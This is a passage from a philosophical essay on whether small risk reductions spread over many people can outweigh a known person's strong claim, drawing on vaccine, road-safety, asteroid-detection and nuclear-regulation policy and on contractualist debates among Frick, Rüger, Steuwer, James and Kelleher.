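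Motorists die in separate crashes, so their risks are independent. NHTSA cannot name anyone the rule will save, but it can be practically certain that the rule will save hundreds of people over a year. Other drivers impose part of the risk, especially on pedestrians. Car buyers pay for the improvement, at an estimated $23 per vehicle.

### Asteroids

Asteroid detection is the clearest case of a tiny benefit. NASA's estimates imply that an object 140 metres across, large enough to devastate a region, hits the earth about once every 20,000 years. An object a kilometre across, which could disrupt the global climate, hits once in several hundred thousand years, and one ten kilometres across, like the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, about once in 100 million years. Smaller objects arrive more often. One about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured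 more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass.

Astronomers have already found nearly all the near-earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, and none is on course to hit the earth in the next hundred years. They have found fewer than half of those larger than 140 metres. NASA is building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor to look for the rest, and the telescope should find at least two-thirds of them within five years of starting its survey. When NASA approved the project in 2022, it set the cost at $1.2 billion and promised to launch by June 2028. It later aimed for September 2027.

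*Defending Planet Earth*, a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, put the expected number of deaths from asteroids at 91 a year worldwide. This is a long-run average, since almost every year has no deaths and a very few have enormous numbers. For each of the 6.9 billion people then alive, the risk of death was about one in 76 million per year, or slightly more than one in a million over a lifetime of 80 years. The NEO Surveyor telescope can remove only part of that risk, so its benefit to each person is even smaller. That benefit is much closer to the one from Arthur's donation than to the one from the diphtheria vaccine.

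Whether an asteroid is on course to hit the earth does not depend on whether anyone has seen it, so detection saves people only if they then deflect the asteroid or evacuate the area. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 had about a 3% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Further observations soon lowered that estimate almost to zero, but they did not make anyone safer, because the asteroid's path had not changed.

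The risk is strongly correlated, since everyone near the point of impact would die together. In any century there is about a 99.5 per cent chance that no 140-metre object will hit the earth, so the telescope will very probably save no one. Curran says the same about Arthur's donation. American taxpayers pay the whole cost, about $3.50 each, although the telescope protects everyone in the world.

### Nuclear power

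Nuclear regulators begin by deciding how much risk may remain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two safety goals in 1986. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying from cancer. The NRC converts these limits to about one in two million per person per year for sudden death and one in 500,000 for cancer.

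These are limits on the remaining risk, so they don't measure how much safety regulation has reduced it. The NRC values a safety improvement by the radiation dose it would prevent. It assumes that each rem of radiation adds about 5.8 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying from cancer, so a millirem (a thousandth of a rem) adds about one in 1.7 million. Americans receive around 300 millirem a year from natural sources. An improvement that spares each neighbour of a plant one millirem does almost exactly as much for her as Arthur's donation does for a citizen.

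Nuclear power carries both correlated and independent risks. One reactor accident could expose everybody downwind, so their risks of exposure are correlated. Among people who had received small doses, though, whether one person developed cancer would be independent of whether another did. Routine releases of radiation create only this independent risk. In either case, the plant's operator creates the danger, pays for protection against it, and passes much of the cost to its customers, who may live far from the plant.

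| Policy | Reduction in an average person's lifetime risk of death | Independent or correlated | Natural or imposed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, US | 1 in 150 | Largely independent across a country, though outbreaks cluster | Natural, but spread by people | Government, private insurers and parents |
| Rotavirus vaccine, US | 1 in 175,000 | Largely independent | Natural, but spread by people | Government, private insurers and parents |
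| Automatic emergency braking, US | 1 in 12,000 | Independent | Partly imposed by other drivers | Car buyers |
| Asteroid detection | Less than 1 in a million | Correlated | Natural | US taxpayers |
| Nuclear regulation, US | 1 in 1.7 million for each millirem prevented | Accidents correlated; cancers from routine releases independent | Imposed | Operators and their customers |

The vaccine figures are Zhou and colleagues' estimates of deaths divided by the number of children, and the other lifetime figures assume that a policy or hazard continues unchanged for 80 years. All the figures are imprecise, but errors of a factor of two or three would not change the order of the rows much. The diphtheria vaccine gives each person a substantial benefit. Of these policies, asteroid detection and the smaller improvements at nuclear plants most resemble the AI research in Curran's case.

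### How regulators add small risks together

Government analysts routinely add up tiny benefits to different people. American regulators use the value of a statistical life, the amount that a large group of people would together pay to reduce the expected number of deaths among them by one. Suppose each of a million people would pay $13.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. Together they would pay $13.2 million, the value that the US Department of Transportation set for 2023, to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate such values mainly from the extra wages that workers receive in more dangerous jobs.

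Americans buy about 15.5 million new cars and light trucks a year, so saving 360 lives a year with automatic braking means saving one life for every 43,000 vehicles. Equipping those vehicles at $23 each costs about $1 million. An analyst using the department's value would approve the rule even if it saved only a tenth as many lives and prevented no injuries.

Official practice is plainly aggregative here, because the value assigned to a policy does not depend on how its benefits are distributed. Removing a one-in-100 risk from each of 100 people has the same value as removing a one-in-a-million risk from each of a million, since either policy prevents one expected death. Pairwise comparison would clearly favour the hundred people, because each of them faces a much larger risk.

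Radiation regulators add risks in the same way with collective dose, the sum of the doses received by everyone in a group. If 100,000 people each receive one millirem, their collective dose is 100 person-rem. Since 2022 the NRC has valued each person-rem at $5,200, up from $2,000. It calculated the new figure by multiplying a value of a statistical life of $9 million by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. The agency would value an improvement that spared 100,000 people one millirem each at $520,000, the same as one that spared 100 people one rem each.

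This sum makes sense as an estimate of deaths only if risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, an assumption called the linear no-threshold model. Some scientists think very low doses do less harm than the model implies, or none. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the model and on the principle that operators should keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, and to complete the resulting rules by November 2026. If the agency decided that one millirem did no harm, the $520,000 benefit would be zero. The agency would have changed its mind about biology, and a philosopher who believes that small claims don't add up would have nothing to object to in its moral reasoning, because there would be no claims to add.

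### Where regulators stop adding

Regulators also don't decide everything by total costs and benefits. The NRC forbids a plant to expose any member of the public to more than 100 millirem a year, whatever the benefit to everyone else. By the agency's own assumptions, that dose carries a risk of about one in 17,000. Before ordering an improvement to an existing reactor, the agency normally asks whether the benefits justify the cost, but it skips that question if the improvement is necessary for what the law calls adequate protection of the public.

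British regulators set limits of this kind across many industries. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is intolerable for a worker, and above one in 10,000 for a member of the public exposed to a risk that someone else imposes. Below these limits, an employer must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The executive regarded risks below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable and did not usually ask for further action.

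A government that applied this lower threshold to everything would have to keep trying to reduce the average American's risk of dying on the road, even by one part in a million at a time, because that risk is more than 100 times the threshold. It could ignore the risk from asteroids, which is about 1/76 of the threshold, yet NASA is spending $1.2 billion on it. Regulators sometimes disregard small risks, but they have no common rule about when to do so.

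The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most national regulators follow, has criticised adding up small doses most directly. Its 2007 recommendations advised against estimating cancer deaths by summing trivial doses over large populations or long periods. If each of eight billion people received a tenth of a millirem, for example, the commission's own risk estimate of about five per cent per sievert (100 rem) would yield 400 deaths, but the commission advises against making this calculation.

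The commission's reason is uncertainty, so opponents of aggregation can't claim its warning as official support. Nobody has been able to measure the effect of a tenth of a millirem, so the 400 deaths might not occur at all, and multiplying by eight billion magnifies any error in the assumed risk. Curran stipulates the risks in his cases, and the disagreement is about what to do when the risks are known. The ICRP's warning doesn't address that question, though it would apply to a real risk estimate based on equally weak evidence.

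The commission recommends restrictions on individual doses partly for fairness, because cutting the total dose as cheaply as possible could leave a few people, such as maintenance workers, with very large doses. Like anti-aggregative philosophers, it holds that many small benefits cannot justify an unlimited burden on one person. But a cap on individual burdens is much weaker than pairwise comparison, because regulators still aggregate across people once everyone is below the cap.

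A cap wouldn't help Donald either. The volcano project doesn't expose him to any risk, and he objects that the government has left him with an illness he already had. Kelleher draws this distinction in discussing health policy, where an official who pays for one treatment instead of another declines to reduce some people's risks but doesn't increase them. Whether or not the distinction matters morally, a rule against imposing large risks doesn't require a government to help the person with the largest claim.

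### What regulators' habits can prove

These practices show that the policies in the reductio are real and that officials defend them by adding up small risks, but not that the officials are right. A philosopher who thinks the NRC should not treat a million tiny risks like a few large ones is unlikely to change her mind on learning that it routinely does. At most, the long public acceptance of these methods is some evidence that people do not find them monstrous, and that evidence is weakened by the fact that few people know how the methods work.

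It may also be possible to defend the same policies without adding anyone's claims to anyone else's. A car buyer pays $23 for the new brakes. If she values her own and her passengers' safety at roughly the official rate, a reduction in deaths of one per 43,000 vehicles is worth about $300 to her. Some of that benefit goes to pedestrians, but even a tenth of it would cover the price. An official could approve the rule because it is a good bargain for nearly everyone it affects, without relying on the total of 360 lives. This defence is harder to give for NEO Surveyor, which Americans pay for but which protects everyone, and for reactor improvements, which distant customers pay for.

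The value of a statistical life is derived from choices that people make about small risks to themselves. It doesn't measure how much anyone would pay to escape certain death, which for most people is everything they have. An analyst who uses $13.2 million to choose between two road schemes is therefore not claiming that Donald's life is worth $13.2 million, or that his claim equals a million claims of one-millionth the size. That conclusion would require adding the moral premise that opponents of aggregation reject.

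The policies also compete with patients for money less often than their budgets suggest. Kelleher points out that most population-wide preventive measures do not save money overall, although they may still be worth their cost. Childhood vaccination in the United States is an exception. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it costs $240 billion in direct spending and avoids $780 billion in medical and related costs, so a government that cancelled it to pay for treatments would eventually have less money for patients. The critics' argument therefore fails against the diphtheria vaccine for two reasons. The vaccine does a great deal for each child, and it takes nothing from Donald in the long run. The money for NEO Surveyor, by contrast, comes from a federal budget that could pay for his treatment many times over, and nobody expects the telescope to recover its cost.

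## Justifying policies by each person's prospects

The simplest ex ante defence of safety policy is that a measure is justifiable to each person separately if its expected benefit to her outweighs its burden on her, however small the benefit. If a rule requiring automatic braking meets this condition for everyone it affects, nobody has a claim against it, so the official who approves it has no competing claims to weigh.

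### Three vaccines

Frick (2015) gives the best-known version of this defence in *Contractualism and social risk*. In his case Mass Vaccination, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting no protection at all. The risks are independent, so about 1,000 children will die, and nobody can say which.
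- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely. It does nothing for the other 1,000, and we know who they are because of a peculiarity in their genes.

Rüger suggests numbers for the outcomes. Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Each child can then expect the following:

| | A child with the genetic peculiarity | Any other child |
|---|---|---|
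| Vaccine 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Vaccine 3 | 0 | 10 |

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 because Vaccine 2 is better for every child, so no child has a claim against it. But he prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because each of the 1,000 doomed children would lose 8 units under Vaccine 3, while any other child would lose 2 under Vaccine 1. He also prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3, which would take 9.99 units from each doomed child to give each of the others an extra 0.01.

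A utilitarian would agree with Frick that Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 1, but would disagree about Vaccine 3. Vaccines 2 and 3 both produce 9.99 million units of well-being in expectation, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between them and rank Vaccine 1 last. Frick's ranking is still anti-aggregative because it doesn't let the other 999,000 children outweigh the doomed ones.

Someone who reasons ex post would choose Vaccine 1, because Vaccine 2 is almost certain to leave at least one child dead, and that child's claim to avoid death is stronger than any other child's claim to avoid a paralysed leg. But this choice would disable a million children to avoid a risk that each of them would be wise to take.

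Frick argues for Vaccine 2 by starting with one child. If Ann were the only child at risk, we would surely give her Vaccine 2, since it is a much better bet for her. If we add a second child in the same position, her interests don't conflict with Ann's, so we have no reason to change our minds. The same holds for every further child up to the millionth. The argument supports the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any alternative would. We could truthfully tell all the children, including those who later die, that we chose what was best for them given what we knew. Rüger ultimately rejects the principle but finds the argument "very seductive".

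### Why governments need to discount risks

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, defends the ex ante reading by appealing to ordinary public policy. Almost any large public project will eventually kill someone. If contractualists let that person object to her actual death, her objection will outweigh everyone else's interest in the project, and contractualists will have to condemn most public policy. James doubts that the burden of taking endless precautions could outweigh an objection to premature death. On the ex ante reading, she can object only to a small risk of death, which that burden can outweigh.

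How small a risk seems also depends on who is deciding. James points out that a driver may reasonably ignore the risk of killing someone on one trip to the store, but a regulator who sees the pattern across thousands of such trips may have to adjust the rules.

The ex ante reading risks turning contractualism into cost-benefit analysis. James replies by distinguishing the "bad aggregation" of utilitarians from a "good aggregation" that public life can't do without. On his view, officials may make decisions by adding up costs and benefits if their use of this method is justifiable to each person. The method must improve people's prospects generally and leave nobody with a reasonable claim against the risks she bears. So even if workers are better off with their dangerous jobs than without them, their employer must make the work safer if it can afford to. On this account, a transport department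 could keep using the value of a statistical life without accepting that many small claims ever outweigh a large one.

### Choosing a rule before anyone is ill

Appealing to each person's prospects does not justify spending on prevention when a dying patient needs the money, because her prospects would be far better if she got it. Frick judges such choices as they arise and holds that a known victim facing certain death has the stronger claim. A stronger form of the ex ante defence justifies the standing rule that would have been best for each person before anyone knew who the patient would be. James credits the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz with explaining how contractualists can assess rules in this way. A person's prospects under a rule depend on her chances, over time, of belonging to the larger or the smaller group of people who need help.

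Suppose a government responsible for a million people can spend a sum of money each year either on rescuing one patient from a fatal illness or on preventing five deaths by making roads safer. Everyone is equally likely to be the patient and equally likely to be among the five. A rule of always rescuing the patient lowers each person's annual risk of death by one in a million, while a rule of always preventing the five deaths lowers it by five in a million. Over 80 years, the rescue rule has a one in 12,500 chance of saving a given person's life, and the prevention rule has a one in 2,500 chance. Before anyone falls ill, everyone has a claim to the prevention rule and no one has a claim against it.

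The comparison changes if the government waits until the patient is in hospital. On the scale used for Catastrophic Risk, where a death counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, her claim to the money is worth 1,000,000 and everyone else's is worth 5. Her claim is stronger in all 999,999 pairwise comparisons, although the same money would still save five times as many people on the roads.

The argument can also be used to answer Donald, the patient who competes with the volcano project. He lives in another city, so the project itself does not benefit him. But a general rule of protecting cities from whatever threatens them may have improved his prospects more than a rule of paying for expensive treatments.

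The argument depends on the assumption of equal chances, and that assumption may prove too much. If everyone has the same chance of benefiting, each person's expected benefit is the total divided by the population, so the rule that does the most good overall is always best for everyone. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to defend utilitarianism. Applied to Late Train, it gives the answer that opponents of aggregation set out to avoid. Suppose there are ten million passengers and each would lose 1 unit by being late. Someone who was equally likely to be any of the people involved would have a one-in-ten-million chance of being the man on the track, an expected loss of 0.1 units. She would do better under a rule that let the train run him over.

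Rawls rejected Harsanyi's argument. He thought that people selecting the basic institutions of their society should act as if they did not know their odds of ending up in any position, and should therefore guard against the worst one. Someone that cautious would stop the train to save the man on the track. But she would have no reason to prefer prevention to rescue unless she let the number of deaths break the tie, because the worst result under either rule is that she dies. She would also reject Vaccine 2, contrary to Frick's verdict, because it might kill her and Vaccine 1 would not.

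A defender could instead use people's real chances, but these are unequal. A woman with a hereditary disease might have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of being the patient whom the rescue rule would save. That rule would be worth 1,000 units a year to her and the prevention rule only 5, so she would have a claim of 995 units against prevention. Nobody else's claim for prevention exceeds about 4. One such person would reverse the result of pairwise comparison, and genetic testing identifies more of them every year.

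Scanlon's own method doesn't rely on particular people's odds. As James explains, when Scanlon considers whether people must help one another, he asks how important help is to a person who needs it, and ignores the fact that a fortunate family is unlikely ever to need it. This stops the fortunate from rejecting duties of aid, but it doesn't favour prevention, because a patient's reason for wanting treatment keeps its full strength however unlikely she once was to fall ill.

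### Measures that benefit nobody in particular

The ex ante defence also has trouble with measures that would save lives but are not worthwhile for any participant. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions about many of Rose's cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. John calls the troublesome kind of case an absolute prevention paradox. In Curran's Side Effects, for example, a pill would save a life but nobody has reason to take it.

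This objection is weaker than it appears. A measure that makes every person worse off in expectation also lowers total expected well-being, so a utilitarian would reject it too. Only someone who reasons ex post, or who thinks that saving a life justifies any number of small burdens, will find the ex ante verdict mistaken. To challenge a defender of public health, a critic would need to find a widely accepted policy that makes everyone worse off in expectation.

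Some vaccinations come close. *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* (Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu, 2018) observes that chickenpox is seldom dangerous to a healthy child. Such a child might therefore do better without the vaccine, whose side effects include a serious allergic reaction in about one recipient in a million. A child might also do better without the measles vaccine if she will always live among vaccinated people.

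Neither vaccine is an absolute prevention paradox, because vaccinating healthy people protects babies too young for the injection and people with weakened immune systems. For some of them, the risk of infection is far more serious than the risk a healthy child runs by having the vaccine, so pairwise comparison can favour vaccinating her. The ex ante defence also supports a measles programme as a whole, even if the last child's own dose would do her no good. Her parents need some further reason to take part, such as Giubilini and colleagues' argument that people should share fairly in the burdens of protecting one another.

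### Known and unknown victims

Rüger thinks the ex ante view goes wrong by treating known and unknown victims so differently. Suppose tests have shown that exactly 1,000 of the million children have genes that make Vaccine 3 useless, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of which children they are. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed. The ex ante view must therefore permit the vaccine, though it forbids the same vaccine when the names are known. Frick accepts a similar verdict, holding that if the test to identify the children a vaccine would fail is very expensive, we may give the vaccine without identifying them.

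Rüger cannot see why the missing names should matter, since 1,000 children are doomed either way. He imagines two such vaccines, each of which would fail a different, unknown group of 1,000. We have no reason to prefer one to the other, so we pick at random. Then, before the injections begin, someone recovers the list of children the chosen vaccine would fail. On the ex ante view, we would now have to switch, because the children on the list have very strong claims against the chosen vaccine, while nobody has more than a weak claim against the alternative. Rüger argues that switching would be arbitrary, because it would only favour one group of doomed children over another.

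In Rüger's other example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter, disfiguring the occupants. Rüger puts life with the disfigurement at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we must save her, since she would lose 10 units and each of the others only 0.5.

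Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being there. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 units if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should therefore let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger regards this as the kind of aggregation that contractualism was supposed to rule out.

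Frick calls his method counting the numbers without aggregating. He holds that the number of hostages matters because it affects each hostage's own chances. That is true, but the verdict changes at exactly the point where adding up the losses would change it. If there are 20 people in the strong boxes, their disfigurements add up to 10 units, the same as one death, and each hostage's prospects are equal under either option. With 21, every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box. A contractualist can't avoid this result by also counting total well-being, because, as Rüger notes, the total favours killing the one as well. Suikkanen makes a related criticism in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identities.

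In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) tries to repair the ex ante view by discounting a claim only when the outcome is really a matter of chance. In one example, a government can avert a disaster only by releasing a hazard over Florida, where a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg, or over California, where one of 40 million people will die. The Californian who will die has a genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who has it. Steuwer argues that this person is already doomed and can object to certain death, so the government must choose Florida. If a truly random process were going to select the victim, nobody would be doomed in advance, so each Californian would have only a weak claim and the government could choose California.

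This removes the difference between the vaccine with the lost records and Vaccine 3, but it makes the permissibility of vaccination depend on what causes the deaths. Suppose a vaccine against a disabling but survivable disease kills one recipient in a million. If a random mutation causes the deaths, the vaccine improves every recipient's prospects. If a hidden gene causes them, the people who carry it have undiscounted claims against death, which outweigh anyone's claim against disability. Steuwer accepts this consequence on the ground that being unlucky is morally different from never having had a chance. A health ministry that knew only the death rate would have to find out the cause before it could judge whether vaccination was permissible.

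### Fair plans with unacceptable steps

A plan can improve everyone's prospects at the start and still require something terrible later. Suppose a government chooses a few citizens by lot and performs dangerous medical experiments on them against their will, and the results save many more people than the experiments kill. Before the draw, the scheme lowers everyone's risk of death, but few people would think this makes it permissible.

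Frick answers with his Decomposition Test, which requires each action in a plan to be justifiable to each person at the time it is performed. The experiments fail because, after the draw, particular people have overwhelming claims against being used. Vaccine 2 passes because giving it never requires anyone to harm or abandon a child already known to be a victim.

Steuwer discusses a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, which Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. Only one bomber crew in four survived its missions. By loading half the planes with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, the commanders could have sent half the pilots, chosen by lot, to certain death and spared the rest. Each pilot's risk of dying would have fallen from 75 to 50 per cent, but they rejected the plan. The Decomposition Test seems to explain why, because once the lots were drawn, the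 commanders would have had to send known men to their deaths.

But Steuwer then changes the story so that every pilot takes off without anyone knowing which planes carry the bombs. Each order to fly now passes Frick's test, since every pilot still has a 50 per cent chance of survival. Steuwer finds this version just as objectionable. If he is right, planners could get an objectionable policy past the test merely by not finding out whom they were condemning.

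The test also creates a problem for the argument from standing rules. The prevention rule may be in everyone's interest when the government adopts it in January, but in June an official has to apply it by refusing treatment to an identified patient, who by then has by far the strongest claim. If every step must be justifiable when someone takes it, the prevention rule fails just as the experiments do.

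A defender of prevention therefore needs a different explanation of what is wrong with the experiments. The obvious one is that experimenters use their victims' bodies, while an official who refuses treatment leaves a patient with an illness she already had. James similarly suggests that a person's interest in controlling her own body might rule out appealing to the lives saved, whatever her odds of being selected. If so, the experiments are wrong regardless of when we judge them, and the defender can drop the Decomposition Test and keep the standing rule. But Steuwer doubts that the wrongness of killing explains the objection in the pilots' case. He thinks it would be just as objectionable to let the mission continue if saboteurs had drained the fuel, so that the commanders were no longer the killers.

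### What the patient can say in June

Even if refusing treatment is unlike experimenting on someone, the patient can ask why a choice she would have made in January should bind her in June. She never agreed to the prevention rule. At most she would have agreed, and only because she did not know that she would fall ill. Steuwer thinks this defence of ex post reasoning is partly right. We should give no weight to consent that a person would give only because she did not know facts that were already settled, since a guardian who knew them would have refused on her behalf. But if her illness was still a matter of chance in January, nobody could have known that she would fall ill, and the consent she would have given counts. This distinction helps a patient whose genes had already determined her illness more than one who caught an infection in May.

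The defender's best answer is that the patient has already benefited from the rule. For as long as it has been in force, it has made her less likely to die on the roads, and a rescue rule would have protected her less. This answer has some force if she is fifty and has only just fallen ill, but none if she is a newborn with a fatal condition, because she has never had average prospects and has gained nothing from the rule. The rule was good for her only from an imaginary standpoint before her birth, where she might have turned out to be anybody. Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from that same standpoint.

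The same trouble arises over compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If a vaccine improved everyone's prospects, the person it injures seems to have no grounds for objecting. James treats compensation as a new question about what people can reasonably expect of one another now that the harm has happened. That answer is sensible, but if an injured person can ask what others owe her now, it is unclear why someone who has fallen ill can't ask the same.

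### From vaccines to asteroids

The ex ante defence works best for childhood vaccination. Nearly every child has better prospects with the programme than without it, and the diphtheria vaccine alone substantially improves her chances of survival.

Automatic braking is almost as easy to justify. A buyer who values safety at the official rate gets about $300 worth of it for $23, and pedestrians gain without paying. Someone who buys a car and hardly drives it may lose a few dollars on balance.

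The costs and benefits of asteroid detection are more closely balanced. The NEO Surveyor telescope costs each American about $3.50, which at the official rate is the value of removing a risk of one in 3.8 million. A person's lifetime risk from asteroids is slightly more than one in a million, so the telescope would have to remove about a quarter of it to be worth the price to an American taxpayer, though people in other countries get their protection free. Whether it can remove that much depends partly on whether anyone manages to deflect the asteroids it finds, which would cost more.

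Nuclear regulation doesn't benefit everyone who pays for it, so the defender has to compare claims. Suppose an improvement to a plant would spare each of 100,000 neighbours one millirem of radiation and would cost $5 million, which the operator would recover by charging ten million customers 50 cents each. At the regulator's rate, the improvement is worth $5.20 to each neighbour. A neighbour's claim is therefore about ten times as strong as a distant customer's, and the ex ante view requires the improvement. But the total benefit is only $520,000, about a tenth of the cost, so in this case pairwise comparison requires more safety than the regulator's own method of adding up costs and benefits.

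These results assume that nobody with a much stronger claim needs the money. If a known patient with such a claim needs it, the simple defence no longer justifies any of the policies by itself, and a defender must rely on the argument from standing rules.

Neither form of the defence depends on whether a risk is independent or correlated. Steuwer describes three dangers that each give 40 million Californians a one-in-40-million chance of death. A giant roulette wheel will drop a ball on exactly one of them, or a separate gun may fire at each person, or a gas may turn toxic and kill everybody. The number of deaths could differ greatly, but each Californian's prospects are the same. Someone who judges policies only by individual prospects must therefore value protection from an asteroid exactly as much as brakes that lower each person's risk by the same amount. Any reason to exclude a measure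 because it guards against a correlated risk must come from outside the ex ante view.

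## When a known patient competes with prevention

A prevention programme is hardest to justify when the money for it could instead save somebody who will otherwise die. The philosopher Norman Daniels gives an example in which there are only five tablets, and Alice will die unless she takes all five. Five other people each have a one-in-five chance of dying from the same disease, and one tablet each would remove that risk. Either use of the tablets saves one life in expectation. Daniels believes we have a stronger obligation to treat Alice, because she is worse off than any of the other five.

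Daniels makes the case more extreme for readers who don't share this intuition. Alice now needs 1,000 pills, which could instead remove a 0.1 per cent risk of death from each of 1,000 people. He thinks that as the risk is spread across more people, most readers will at some point agree that its concentration matters morally. Kelleher, who examines the case in detail, takes Daniels to favour Alice even if it is certain that exactly one of the 1,000 would die without the pills.

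Daniels doesn't turn this into an objection to public health, because he suspects that the concentration of risk matters only for breaking ties. If the medicine that would cure Alice could instead protect a million people from a five-in-a-million risk of death, it would save five lives, and he would give it to the million. Kelleher sees no theoretical basis for limiting concentration to ties. Alice's claim is 200,000 times as strong as anyone else's. If we compare claims one against one and so give her the tablets when she competes with five people, we should also give her the medicine when she competes with a million.

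### The trapped miner

The medical ethicist Tony Hope defends prevention against claims like Alice's. He grants that the best reason for paying more to save a known patient is that prevention makes little difference to anyone's chance of dying. A person could rationally give up that small benefit to help save someone else. Kelleher adds that people accept similar risks when they drive to a shop for a cupcake, so a whole population might reasonably agree to give up a little safety to help the very ill.

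Hope thinks it would be wrong for public policy to encourage this, and he argues for that conclusion with a story about a trapped miner. Rescue parties of several sizes could save the miner. The more people join, the safer each of them is, but the expected number of deaths rises:

| Rescuers | Each rescuer's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
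| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

A volunteer who has already decided to help should want to join the largest party, where her risk is a tenth of that in the smallest. But that party would lose about ten people to save one, which Hope calls "highly problematic from a moral point of view". He compares it to a health service that spends more per year of life gained on kidney dialysis than on cholesterol-lowering statins. He says such a service is in effect volunteering for a rescue party the people who would have benefited from statins.

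Kelleher agrees with Hope that prevention should win but finds three gaps in the argument. One is that the rescuers in Hope's analogy take on a new danger, while a person who goes without statins keeps a risk she already had, so Hope cannot assume the cases match. Kelleher isn't sure how much this weakens the analogy, since trading ten lives for one may look foolish whether the risk is new or existing.

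Hope also leaves out every reason for saving the miner except the badness of death. Kelleher gives the example of the film *Saving Private Ryan*, in which General Marshall sends soldiers to rescue Ryan so that his mother, who has already lost three sons in the war, will not lose a fourth. If she has a strong claim against her government to be spared that risk, the mission might be right even if more people die in it than it saves. Kelleher uses the order to show that counting deaths may not settle a choice in which some people's claims are stronger than others', though he doesn't defend the order itself. Alice's supporters think that her claim is the strongest.

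Finally, Hope stipulates that about ten rescuers will die, whereas many people who go without statins could protect themselves equally well by eating better and exercising. Kelleher considers whether this difference favours treatment. He imagines that every driver already wears a mildly annoying seat belt, and that a new vaccine would protect drivers just as well without one. Many people would refuse to fund this vaccine if the money could cure a few patients with a fatal genetic disease, since the drivers, unlike the patients, can protect themselves.

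He doesn't think the lesson carries over to most real prevention. Many patients who need treatment now are ill because they neglected a small risk earlier, so an official who expects people to look after themselves can't simply favour the sick. Individuals can also reasonably ignore a tiny risk, which is why prevention often needs a public programme. Officials who tried to sort the careful from the careless would probably judge people hastily. The argument from self-help is weaker still against the policies that critics of anti-aggregative views cite, because sensible living can't protect an infant from diphtheria or anyone from an asteroid.

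### Whether Alice has the strongest claim

The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler would deny that Alice's claim is stronger than everyone else's. They compare treating a patient who has AIDS with preventing HIV infections in a large population. Without prevention, many people will develop AIDS, and each of them is as real as the present patient, even though they will suffer later. On this view, if one of the 1,000 people competing with Alice is going to die, that person's claim equals hers, and we could decide by lottery. If five are going to die, we should choose prevention because five equal claims outnumber one.

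Kelleher likes the results but rejects the reasoning. Suppose Alice has a 99 per cent chance of dying, and we cure someone else's headache instead of helping her, but she survives. If her claim depended on what would actually happen to her, she never had one, and we did her no wrong. Kelleher finds this clearly mistaken. He also imagines a million people who each have a truly random one-in-a-million chance of dying within the hour. Any number of them might die, including none, and it would be strange if the number of strong claims to protection depended on how many did.

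These objections work against a view that considers only what actually happens, but they don't refute Curran's ex post reasoner. That reasoner would still recognise that Alice has a very strong claim when she has a 99 per cent chance of dying, whether or not she survives.

Kelleher therefore agrees with Daniels that Alice has the strongest claim, but denies that this entitles her to the medicine. His argument depends on a case about two automated firing squads, only one of which we have time to stop. The first will certainly shoot its only prisoner. The second will shoot one of its 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. Kelleher sees no reason to stop one rather than the other, although the single prisoner has a claim 1,000 times as strong as anyone else's. He reasons that if pairwise comparison doesn't decide this case, it certainly shouldn't decide one in which prevention would save more people.

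Kelleher's example is persuasive, but in it each machine is certain to kill someone if it isn't stopped. Suppose instead that the second machine had a one-in-1,000 chance of shooting all 1,000 prisoners and otherwise shot nobody. The expected number of deaths would still be one, but stopping the machine would almost certainly save no one. Some people who were indifferent between Kelleher's firing squads would now rescue the single prisoner. His example therefore supports vaccines and automatic brakes more directly than it supports asteroid detection or AI research.

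Kelleher admits he isn't sure how much weight his intuition deserves. He draws further support from Daniels, Brock and Wikler, who all favour prevention when it saves more lives, as the philosopher John Broome presumably would. But this consensus doesn't include a strict contractualist who agrees with Kelleher about the strength of Alice's claim and still compares claims one against one, and that is the person critics of anti-aggregative views most need to answer.

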